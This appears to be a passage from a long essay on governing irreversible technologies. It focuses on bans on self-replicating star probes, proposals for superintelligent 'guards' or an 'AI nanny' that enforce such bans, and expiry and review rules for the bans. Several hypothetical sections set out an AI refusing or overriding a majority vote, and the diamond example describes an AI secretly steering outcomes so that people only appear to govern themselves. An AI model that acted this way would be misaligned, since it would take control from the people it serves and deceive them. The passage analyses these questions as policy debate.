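Agreements also fail for ordinary political reasons. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to make use of a pause within a decade or two. If such a deal can last only that long, it could not protect a long reflection of thousands of years, but it could give people time to learn something specific and perhaps to negotiate a better agreement.

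### When the remedy is worse than the risk

Bostrom argues that to survive a black ball that anyone could use, governments would need extremely effective preventive policing, and the world would need institutions strong enough to make every government take part. His example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers respond when software detects a suspicious act. He argues that this might be the only protection if such a technology appeared, but he doesn't recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it.

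The economist Bryan Caplan made the strongest objection in 2008, in an essay on totalitarianism as a global catastrophic risk. Totalitarian regimes have usually fallen because of succession struggles, defeat in war or comparison with freer neighbours. A totalitarian world government would face neither foreign armies nor freer neighbours, so it could cause the lock-in that Forethought warns of. Caplan worried that people who fear other disasters will ask for the institutions that make totalitarianism on this scale possible.

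Suppose worldwide surveillance would remove a 5 percent risk of catastrophe this century but bring a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny. It would be worth having only if the tyranny was less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who propose such a system tend to imagine themselves or someone like them in charge, so they probably underestimate the risk of tyranny. But Caplan's objection doesn't show that the urn contains no black balls, and someone who accepts both arguments has reason to look for narrower controls first.

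Past cases suggest that governments can enforce a ban by watching a few essential supplies instead of watching everyone. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and GCSP estimates that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Governments could make similar checks at chip factories. These checks intrude on just a few businesses, but they work only while production stays concentrated. Laboratories can already buy machines that print DNA, and those machines would need their own controls.

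Controls on information are harder to get right. In 2013, researchers who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also kept other laboratories from developing a treatment. When some of those laboratories finally tested the toxin, their results contradicted that belief.

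A second approach is to prepare for the ban to fail. WHO keeps 2.8 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Switzerland, and member states have pledged 27 million more. WHO estimated in 2019 that countries together held 600 to 700 million doses. Stockpiles like these would make an outbreak less deadly whoever caused it, without monitoring of people's private lives. They also reduce what a malicious group could gain by making the virus. Vaccines can make a broken ban survivable because people can still respond after the virus is released. They would have no chance to respond to a replicating probe with a few years' start, so a ban on launching one would have to work the first time.

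## Letting an AI enforce the ban

Inspectors could enforce a ban on replicating probes while every factory able to build one is in the solar system. Once an approved probe has settled another star, the colony there could launch probes of its own, and Earth would learn of it years later. Past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a radio message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Forethought concludes that whoever enforces the rules must already be in the colony and stop violations before they happen. Its plan gives the job to a superintelligence aboard the probe.

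### A guard on every probe

The plan, dated 26 August 2026, develops a passing remark in the AI Futures Project's supplement on space. Forethought calls the guard a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that enforces contracts, protects property, defends its people and does nothing else. The plan would work as follows:

1. People agree on the guard's design and rules before anyone launches, even if this delays the first launch.
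2. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a guard. Very slow craft and craft that can't copy themselves could safely go without one. A guard can't follow a dangerous probe later, because the colony might outrun or overpower it.
3. The guard stays stronger than everyone else in the colony. It watches industry and any new superintelligence, which must either share the guard's aims or be unable to interfere with it.
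4. The guard stops a short list of acts, namely seizing resources that belong to others, doing anything that could destroy the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves.
5. The guard lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, or in breach of rules against wasteful racing.
6. A legitimate authority can change the rules. For example, a vote of everyone might add a prohibition, or scientists might warn all the guards about a newly discovered way of destroying the universe.

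The guards could also enforce contracts, which would help people with different values compromise. Suppose someone on Earth spends resources on what a partner in the Andromeda galaxy values, and the partner promises to do the same in return. If the partner cheats, the person on Earth won't find out for two million years, and will have kept spending resources the whole time. A guard at each end could make both keep the agreement.

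Changing the rules would be slow. If the whole Milky Way voted and officials at its centre counted the votes, the question, the votes and the result would each take about 50,000 years to travel between the centre and the edge. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies would stop receiving messages. Forethought expects few updates, because people will probably know which disasters are physically possible before they leave. That seems reasonable for physics, but people's views about which acts are wrong have kept changing, and the most distant colonies would be stuck with old rules.

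### The authors' own objections

Forethought accepts that the plan is itself a lock-in. If the code bans too much and is hard to change, it could close off moral progress. If it bans too little or is easy to change, rogue colonies will find a way round it. Forethought replies that the alternatives, such as an AI that makes every important decision in each star system, would lock in more. But that comparison leaves out waiting, which locks in less than the plan or its alternatives. A reader of the proposal suggests using the wait to experiment. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time within the solar system, and after each step everyone could see what had gone wrong.

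A flaw shared by every guard could be fatal everywhere, since each guard is stronger than the colony it watches. Building guards to different designs would make it less likely that they all fail, but more likely that some do. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, then using one design means a 1 percent chance that every guard fails. With ten independent designs, that chance is almost zero, but there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one design is flawed. Ten designs are therefore better if the flaw would turn guards into tyrants, because most colonies would be spared, but one design is better if the flaw would let a colony destroy the universe, because a single failure would be enough.

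Forethought wants guards so reliable that the expected number of failures over the whole future is far below one. In a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems and one guard in each, keeping that number below 0.01 would require each guard to have less than a one-in-ten-trillion chance of ever failing. Forethought admits that nobody can achieve this today.

The guards would also need extensive surveillance, though how much could depend on the danger. A few people evading taxes would do little harm, but surveillance for attempts to destroy the universe would have to be extremely thorough. Preventing suffering may require the most intrusive surveillance, because a computer full of happy minds might look the same from the outside as one full of miserable minds, so the guards would have to inspect what people's computers were doing.

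Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the AI guard would enforce only its narrow set of rules. It would not trust any present government with such surveillance, because tools for catching terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably limited powers.

Such a proof needs a precisely written rule. "No probe leaves without a copy of the guard" could probably be made precise, but "no astronomical suffering" would be much harder. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that, according to the project's own supplement, it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. The guard might then help define its own powers, and a proof would be hardest to get for its duty to prevent suffering, which needs the closest watching. A guard that dealt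 only with launches and threats to the universe would be easier to limit, but it would leave victims in distant colonies unprotected.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

An older proposal is an "AI nanny" that would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to create a superintelligence safely. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

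Goertzel's nanny would do much more than Forethought's guard. It would help to end disease and scarcity, and stop technologies that threatened its work. The job of ending scarcity would give it a reason to run the economy, which an AI that only stops launches would not have. Goertzel would give the nanny a strong inhibition against anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. He would also make it open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admits that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

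Goertzel's case depends on a nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably does good. *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, suggesting that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel allowed that it might be hard to make a nanny out of an AI whose designers poorly understood how it worked, but he expected designers to write advanced AI's goals in explicitly. Today's AI favours Muehlhauser and Salamon's view, because the leading systems are trained neural networks and their developers can't simply write in a goal and be sure it will hold.

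Goertzel saw two ways to install an AI nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate, or one group could do it without everyone else's permission. The second would be a unilateral, irreversible act of the kind the nanny is supposed to prevent. He also considered what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw soon after the nanny took charge, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answered only "Oops." Switching on a nanny should therefore also be a decision reserved for humanity as a whole.

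### While humanity has not decided

Suppose humanity creates an AI ruler that is benevolent, stronger than any state and willing to defer to humanity. A company asks to launch a replicating probe before humanity has voted. The AI can't avoid taking a side, since the company will launch unless the AI stops it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, but only where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might agree on not wanting an AI to turn them into paperclips, but not on the best pizza topping. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* objects that the proposal makes rather strong assumptions about how far people's values would converge. If these improved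 people still disagreed about filling the galaxy with minds, the AI would have no shared wish to follow on that question.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open in such cases. He also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. In his example, there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

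This supports blocking the launch, because people could still approve it later. The best reason against blocking is that, like a high voting threshold, it favours people who want to leave things as they are. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence that would prevent wars on Earth and stop countries from claiming parts of space too early. One reader replied that the possibility of war shapes negotiations between states today, and that if an AI ruled out war, whatever happened when talks failed would shape them instead. Opponents of a launch have little reason to negotiate if the AI blocks it until there is an agreement, and companies ready to launch have little reason to negotiate if the AI allows it.

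Allowing the act also respects people's freedom and is sometimes the safer choice, as it might be for a gene drive against malaria. The AI's default should therefore depend on which mistake people could more easily correct. By default, it should block the launch of a probe while letting the company run tests it can undo, and it should allow a treatment that affects only willing patients.

A third option is for the AI to do nothing. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI that couldn't make sense of humanity's wishes to stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down. *SIAI CV critique* asks how this would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. Shutting down protects people from the AI's mistakes, but it would let the company most eager to launch a superintelligence decide whether to do so.

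### When the majority chooses a disaster

Now suppose humanity votes for an irreversible act by the required majority, and the AI predicts a disaster.

| What the AI does | Best reason for | Best reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the vote | People stay in charge, and the AI may be wrong | Nobody can correct the mistake |
| Refuses permanently | It prevents the disaster if the AI is right | The AI now rules, on any subject where it predicts disaster |
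| Refuses only if the vote violates a fixed list of rights | Minorities have protection that no vote can remove | Whoever writes the list binds everyone after them |
| Lets a human judge stop the act | A person has the last word | One person can block a good decision |
| Delays and holds a second vote | People have time to check the AI's warning | A determined majority can still go ahead |

Yudkowsky took the danger of a bad majority seriously. He imagined 80 percent of humanity voting to take away the vote of the other 20 percent, or to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He still refused to build a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights later.

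He was more open to a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion and could only accept or reject it. As he put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But he thought most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge from their time might have rejected a better future. *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI* argues that such a judge would not make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim for.

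The case for carrying out the vote rests on the record of self-government. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for keeping liberal institutions through the changes AI brings rather than making a radical transition to something else. It compares people who want that transition with Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in industrial capitalism but failed to foresee that liberal institutions would steer countries away from the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is more widely spread. That record is a good reason to let people overrule a worried AI on most subjects, because voters can repeal a bad law. It is a much weaker reason to let them overrule the AI on a probe launch, which they can't reverse.

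Delaying and voting again seems the best of these options for a launch. In the earlier model, a majority of five voters wrongly approves a harmful action 3 percent of the time. If approval required two votes with independent errors, the rate would fall to 0.1 percent, and a good action would still pass 94 percent of the time. Real voters would repeat many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. But the AI's warning would give them something new to consider. If they approved the launch again, an AI that still refused would no longer be deferring to them.

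The AI should refuse outright when a majority votes to kill a minority or to change what the minority's members want, since no majority can consent to that on their behalf. This brings back a list of rights, but a very short one that humanity could approve before giving the AI any power.

### Whether the AI may advise

A second vote helps only if people learn something between votes, and the AI may know more than anyone. Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes so he can look, hand him box B, or let him choose wrongly and learn from it. The helper could also secretly move the diamond into box A. Fred would then get his diamond and believe he had chosen well.

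An AI that treated humanity like this might produce excellent results while people only appeared to govern themselves. Opening the boxes is the best model for an AI's advice before a vote, because Fred can check for himself what is inside. If the vote were about launching probes, the AI could show people a test of the replication cap that independent engineers could repeat.

Yudkowsky wanted his own AI to reveal much less. He guessed that it would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might have no way to answer a moral question except by asking the AI. This is a strong reason for the AI not to tell people what to value, but a weak reason for it to withhold facts. If only the AI knew that a launch would destroy the galaxy and it stayed silent, people would vote without knowing the danger.

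Even factual advice could give the AI great power over the result of a vote. Suppose 84 percent of the people who judge for themselves get a question right, and everyone else follows the AI. If the AI is wrong, a simple majority will vote for the wrong answer once about 41 percent of voters follow it. If a launch needs three-quarters of the votes, voters will approve a harmful launch only if about 70 percent of them follow a mistaken AI, but they will reject a good one if about 11 percent do. A high threshold therefore protects people from an AI that wrongly urges action, but not from one that is wrongly cautious.

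A vote can still be humanity's own if people take advice first, just as a patient who follows a doctor's recommendation has still made a decision. But the patient can ask another doctor, and can say no. Voters would likewise need advice from several AI systems built separately by rival groups, since copies of one system would repeat its errors. They could also vote before and after hearing the advice, and publish both results to show how much the advice had changed the outcome. If the AI's side won every time, people would have reason to ask whether the votes still decided anything.

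Yudkowsky hoped that his AI's role would shrink as people became wiser, until their direct votes decided matters. He wrote that he had to make his own decisions, "so that someday I can grow up and vote." In his scheme, however, the AI's model of people determines how much their votes count, so the AI would in effect judge when they had grown up. People would keep more control if they set the conditions for moving to direct votes themselves, before they gave the AI any power to refuse them.

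## Keeping the ban open to change

An authority strong enough to stop every company and country from launching a probe might also be able to prevent its own abolition. Bans have often weakened because the people enforcing them died, lost interest or ran out of money. A mistaken ban enforced by advanced AI might never weaken for these reasons. It would also bind everyone from its first day, whereas a probe would take millions of years to reach most of the galaxy.

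In its plan for AI guards on probes, Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once every reachable star system has settlers and the galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to the others. Most lives might come after that date, so only a small fraction of people would live under the guards' surveillance. But the date is billions of years away, and people living under a badly written rule need to be able to change it within their lifetimes.

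Given this objection, the founders of a ban should settle how it will end before it begins, while nobody depends on it yet. The objection doesn't justify going without bans, because the most eager company would then make a permanent choice for everyone.

### How a ban goes wrong

UN Security Council measures can be hard to end. "Sanctions tend to stick," writes Boon (2014) in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, which finds that the Council's sanctions last much longer than those of regional bodies such as the African Union. The voting rule helps explain this, because ending a measure usually takes a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. One country can therefore keep a measure in force after the others want to end it. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this a "reverse veto", a term from the legal scholar David Caron.

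After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used this power to block any easing of the sanctions on Iraq. The resolutions were vague about what Iraq had to do, so each permanent member could decide for itself whether Iraq had done it, according to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995). One sign that a minority is exploiting its veto is that its members defend the ban by citing conditions that only they can interpret.

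A ban can also last longer than the reasons for it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling, partly because scientists couldn't agree on safe catches and partly because members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. It promised a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest" (International Environmental Agreements Database, *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*). Its scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catches, which the Commission accepted. Members then also wanted an inspection scheme, and the Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes years of argument about observers, DNA registers and costs. In 2005 a Japanese proposal that would have ended the pause failed with 23 votes for and 29 against, short of the three-quarters it needed.

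More members opposed the proposal than supported it, so this was not a small minority blocking everyone else. Many opponents presumably objected to whaling itself, however many whales there were. That is a legitimate reason for a ban, but science can't settle it. When defenders of a ban drop the argument that the review was meant to test, they should have to win a vote on their new one.

Countries that lose faith in a review may leave. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections in 1982, which exempted them from the pause on commercial whaling. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan, which had withdrawn its objection, left the Commission in 2019 to resume it too. These departures lead to the killing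 of hundreds of whales a year, but a single departure from a ban on replicating probes could end the ban.

Those who oversee a ban may also gain power over unrelated matters. Boon describes sanctions resolutions that came to include long-term reform of a country's police and courts. The reforms may have been worthwhile, but they went well beyond stopping a war. Galbraith notes that the United States later cited the resolutions on the first Gulf War as legal justification for the second. The warning sign is that a body takes up a new subject without a new vote.

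Finally, a ban can last because nobody gathers the evidence that would end it. Governments have forbidden the birth of gene-edited children for years while doing little to settle who should decide about it. A sign of this failure is that members of a review repeat the previous review's arguments and cannot name a result that would change their vote.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living generation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force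 four years later. Forethought says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date removes the reverse veto, because the ban's supporters have to win again to keep it. It also gives the ban's opponents a date to wait for. If a 20-year ban had a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it would have a 66 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. A long reflection of thousands of years would need almost everyone to keep supporting the ban.

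Twenty years may also be too long if AI speeds up technology. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation. This would tie the law's duration to the pace of progress, but whoever owned the most computers could use them to make it expire sooner.

A ban with a fixed review date stays in force unless people change it. The Madrid Protocol of 1991 forbids mining in Antarctica. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that this ban has no end date, although people often call it a fifty-year ban. Until 2048, lifting it takes the unanimous agreement of the countries that manage Antarctica. From then on, any of them can call a review conference, where a majority could approve a change if it included three-quarters of the countries that managed Antarctica in 1991. But all of those 1991 countries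 would also have to ratify the change, so any one of them could still block it.

The protocol has a way out of this deadlock. Under *Article 25*, as published by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, if a change adopted by a conference has not come into force within three years, any country may give notice and leave two years later. One country can therefore delay the others but can't hold them forever. That works for mining because other countries could still put pressure on a country that left and opened a mine, but they could do nothing about a probe that had already gone.

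Another provision would suit probes much better. The mining ban can end only if binding rules for judging mining proposals are in force, so mining would never be unregulated.

### Other ways to prevent a permanent ban

Caron proposed in 1993 that when the Security Council creates a measure, the resolution should include a separate voting rule for ending it. A large majority of the Council would be enough, and no member could veto the decision. Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015) recounts that a lawyer for one permanent member had a "quick and dismissive" reaction to the idea. Countries with a veto have little reason to give it up, so the rule is easiest to adopt in a new body, before any country has a veto.

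Naming the findings that would lift a ban prevents members from changing the conditions later. In 1995 the UN Security Council arranged for some sanctions to end after the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement, a condition that was easy to check. But a precise condition can become impossible to meet. In 1999 the Council decided that some sanctions on the Taliban would end once they handed over Osama bin Laden, and, as Galbraith points out, his death made that impossible. A list of required findings therefore needs a procedure for replacing any that no longer make sense.

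Small trials can provide the evidence. In 2004 the Whaling Commission's chairman proposed allowing whaling only in national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. But a trial can become a way around the ban. Japan killed thousands of whales under permits for scientific research, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. The rules for probes should define a trial by what the machines can do, because anyone can claim that a launch is for research.

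A member that sees a trial going wrong needs to be able to stop it quickly, but giving every member a veto would prevent most trials. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests a compromise. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if any state in the deal reported a serious breach, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Galbraith expected states to use this power rarely because doing so would be politically damaging. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China rejected the move. Similarly, one member could halt a probe trial for 30 days, and a majority could then let it resume.

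Separating the people who assess the evidence from those who vote makes it harder to distort the findings to suit a decision. The whaling case shows the limit of this, since the scientists finished their work and the ban stayed. But the separation made it clear that members were no longer disagreeing mainly about whale numbers.

A narrow list of subjects stops a body's powers from growing, but it could also leave the body unable to act on a new danger that its founders didn't foresee. Members could add a subject by the same majority that created the ban, and each addition would have its own expiry date. This would be slower than letting officials decide but much safer.

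### The reversal test

Even with these rules, people may keep a ban only because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with poor service. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. In each group, about 60 percent preferred what they already had, and about 6 percent preferred what the other group had.

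Bostrom and Ord propose a check for this status quo bias. People who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad overall should consider changing it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present value can't be improved. Only a few possible values are likely to be better than those just above and below them, so it would be surprising if the present one were among them. People who can't give a reason have grounds to suspect that they are biased.

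Take a safe heritable edit that would slightly raise average intelligence. Many people think this would be bad for society, but few of them would want to lower intelligence instead. Why should the present average be best? Bostrom and Ord consider several answers:

- Evolution may have found the best level. But it did so for people who had little food and no writing, and it favours having descendants over living well.
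- The change would bring costs, such as new school curricula. But societies would pay these once, and the benefits would last.
- The edit might have unforeseen harms. But it might equally have unforeseen benefits.
- Creating cleverer people may not benefit anyone who would otherwise have existed. But people alive now would gain from the cures and wealth that a more capable generation produced.

Bostrom and Ord also imagine that a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people take a permanent treatment to offset it. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone becomes cleverer than before. If nobody would add new poison to keep intelligence where it was, the higher level seems better, and it would have been worth having even if there had never been any poison. They call this the double reversal test.

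These arguments are strong against a permanent ban on such edits but weaker against a temporary one. Option value can justify waiting even when an edit looks good on average, although Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harms exceed the expected benefits. Passing the test also wouldn't entitle one government to edit a whole generation, because the test concerns whether a change is good, not who may make it. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

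Replicating probes are one such case, since there are none now and the number can't fall below zero. But a ban can be made longer or shorter. Someone who thinks 15 years would be reckless and 25 years oppressive should be able to explain why 20 is right.

### A twenty-year ban on replicating probes

Suppose that most countries, including all those able to build replicating star probes, ban them for twenty years. The ban covers any craft that could settle beyond the solar system and send out more craft, and it forbids even building them. The delay would make humanity lose access to about one part in 250 million of the reachable universe.

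The treaty funds a scientific body for the whole period, so that opponents of launching can't starve it of money. This body answers questions but makes no recommendation, and it never takes part in enforcement. The founders give it three questions, each with a result that would count in favour of lifting the ban:

1. Does a limit on copying hold? Two rival teams must each supervise a million copies without a breach.
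2. Can outsiders tell what a craft is able to build? Inspectors must find the hidden copying equipment in at least 99 of 100 test craft.
3. Could anyone stop a colony that broke the rules? Independent engineers must show a method working in the solar system.

The answer to the first question could justify a small launch without justifying a large one. If a million copies produce no breach, people can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. At that upper limit, a launch of 1,000 copies would lead to 0.003 expected breaches, while one that filled 100 billion star systems would lead to 300,000. The trials would also provide little evidence about what happens to the machines after thousands of years.

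The scientists publish an interim report in year 10 and a final one in year 16, and members vote in year 18. If the space economy reaches Forethought's trigger of 1 percent of the size of Earth's, members vote within two years. They vote on a specific proposal, including how many copies it allows and who will own what the probes reach. Approval normally requires three-quarters of the world's population, counted through national votes, and a majority of states.

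| Share of the population in favour | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters or more | Launches may begin in year 20 under the agreed conditions |
| Two-thirds to three-quarters | The ban continues for five years. Three such results in a row approve the launches |
| Half to two-thirds | The ban continues for five years, and members vote again |
| Less than half | The ban continues for 20 years, with new questions |
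| No valid vote | The ban continues for five years, at most twice, and then lapses |

The three-vote rule means that a minority of 30 percent can delay launches by ten years but can't prevent them forever. A steady two-thirds majority over a decade is also better evidence of public support than three-quarters on one day. More than a third of humanity could still keep the ban in place indefinitely. That is a drawback, but they would have to win a vote every five years, and overruling so many people on something nobody could undo would be worse.

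Before the vote, the organisers ask a random half of a sample of citizens whether to continue the ban. They ask the other half to imagine that no ban exists and decide whether to create one. If far more people would continue the ban than create it, the organisers publish the difference, so that voters know how much of the support may come from habit.

The last row of the table covers a conference that collapses or a dispute that prevents the votes from being counted. If the ban lapsed at once, the most eager company could launch. In the worked example, launching immediately was worth 12 and waiting for the truth was worth 54, so continuing the ban is better if the chance that humanity will eventually decide well is above about 22 percent. After ten years without a valid vote, that chance would look much smaller, and members who couldn't organise a vote probably couldn't enforce a ban either.

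Some countries might try to block a vote so that the ban lapses. Counting only the countries that take part would make this harder, provided they have at least half the world's people. The ban on building also makes a lapse less dangerous. If no company has a finished probe or a factory to make one when the treaty ends, construction would take years and be visible, giving governments time to negotiate a new ban.
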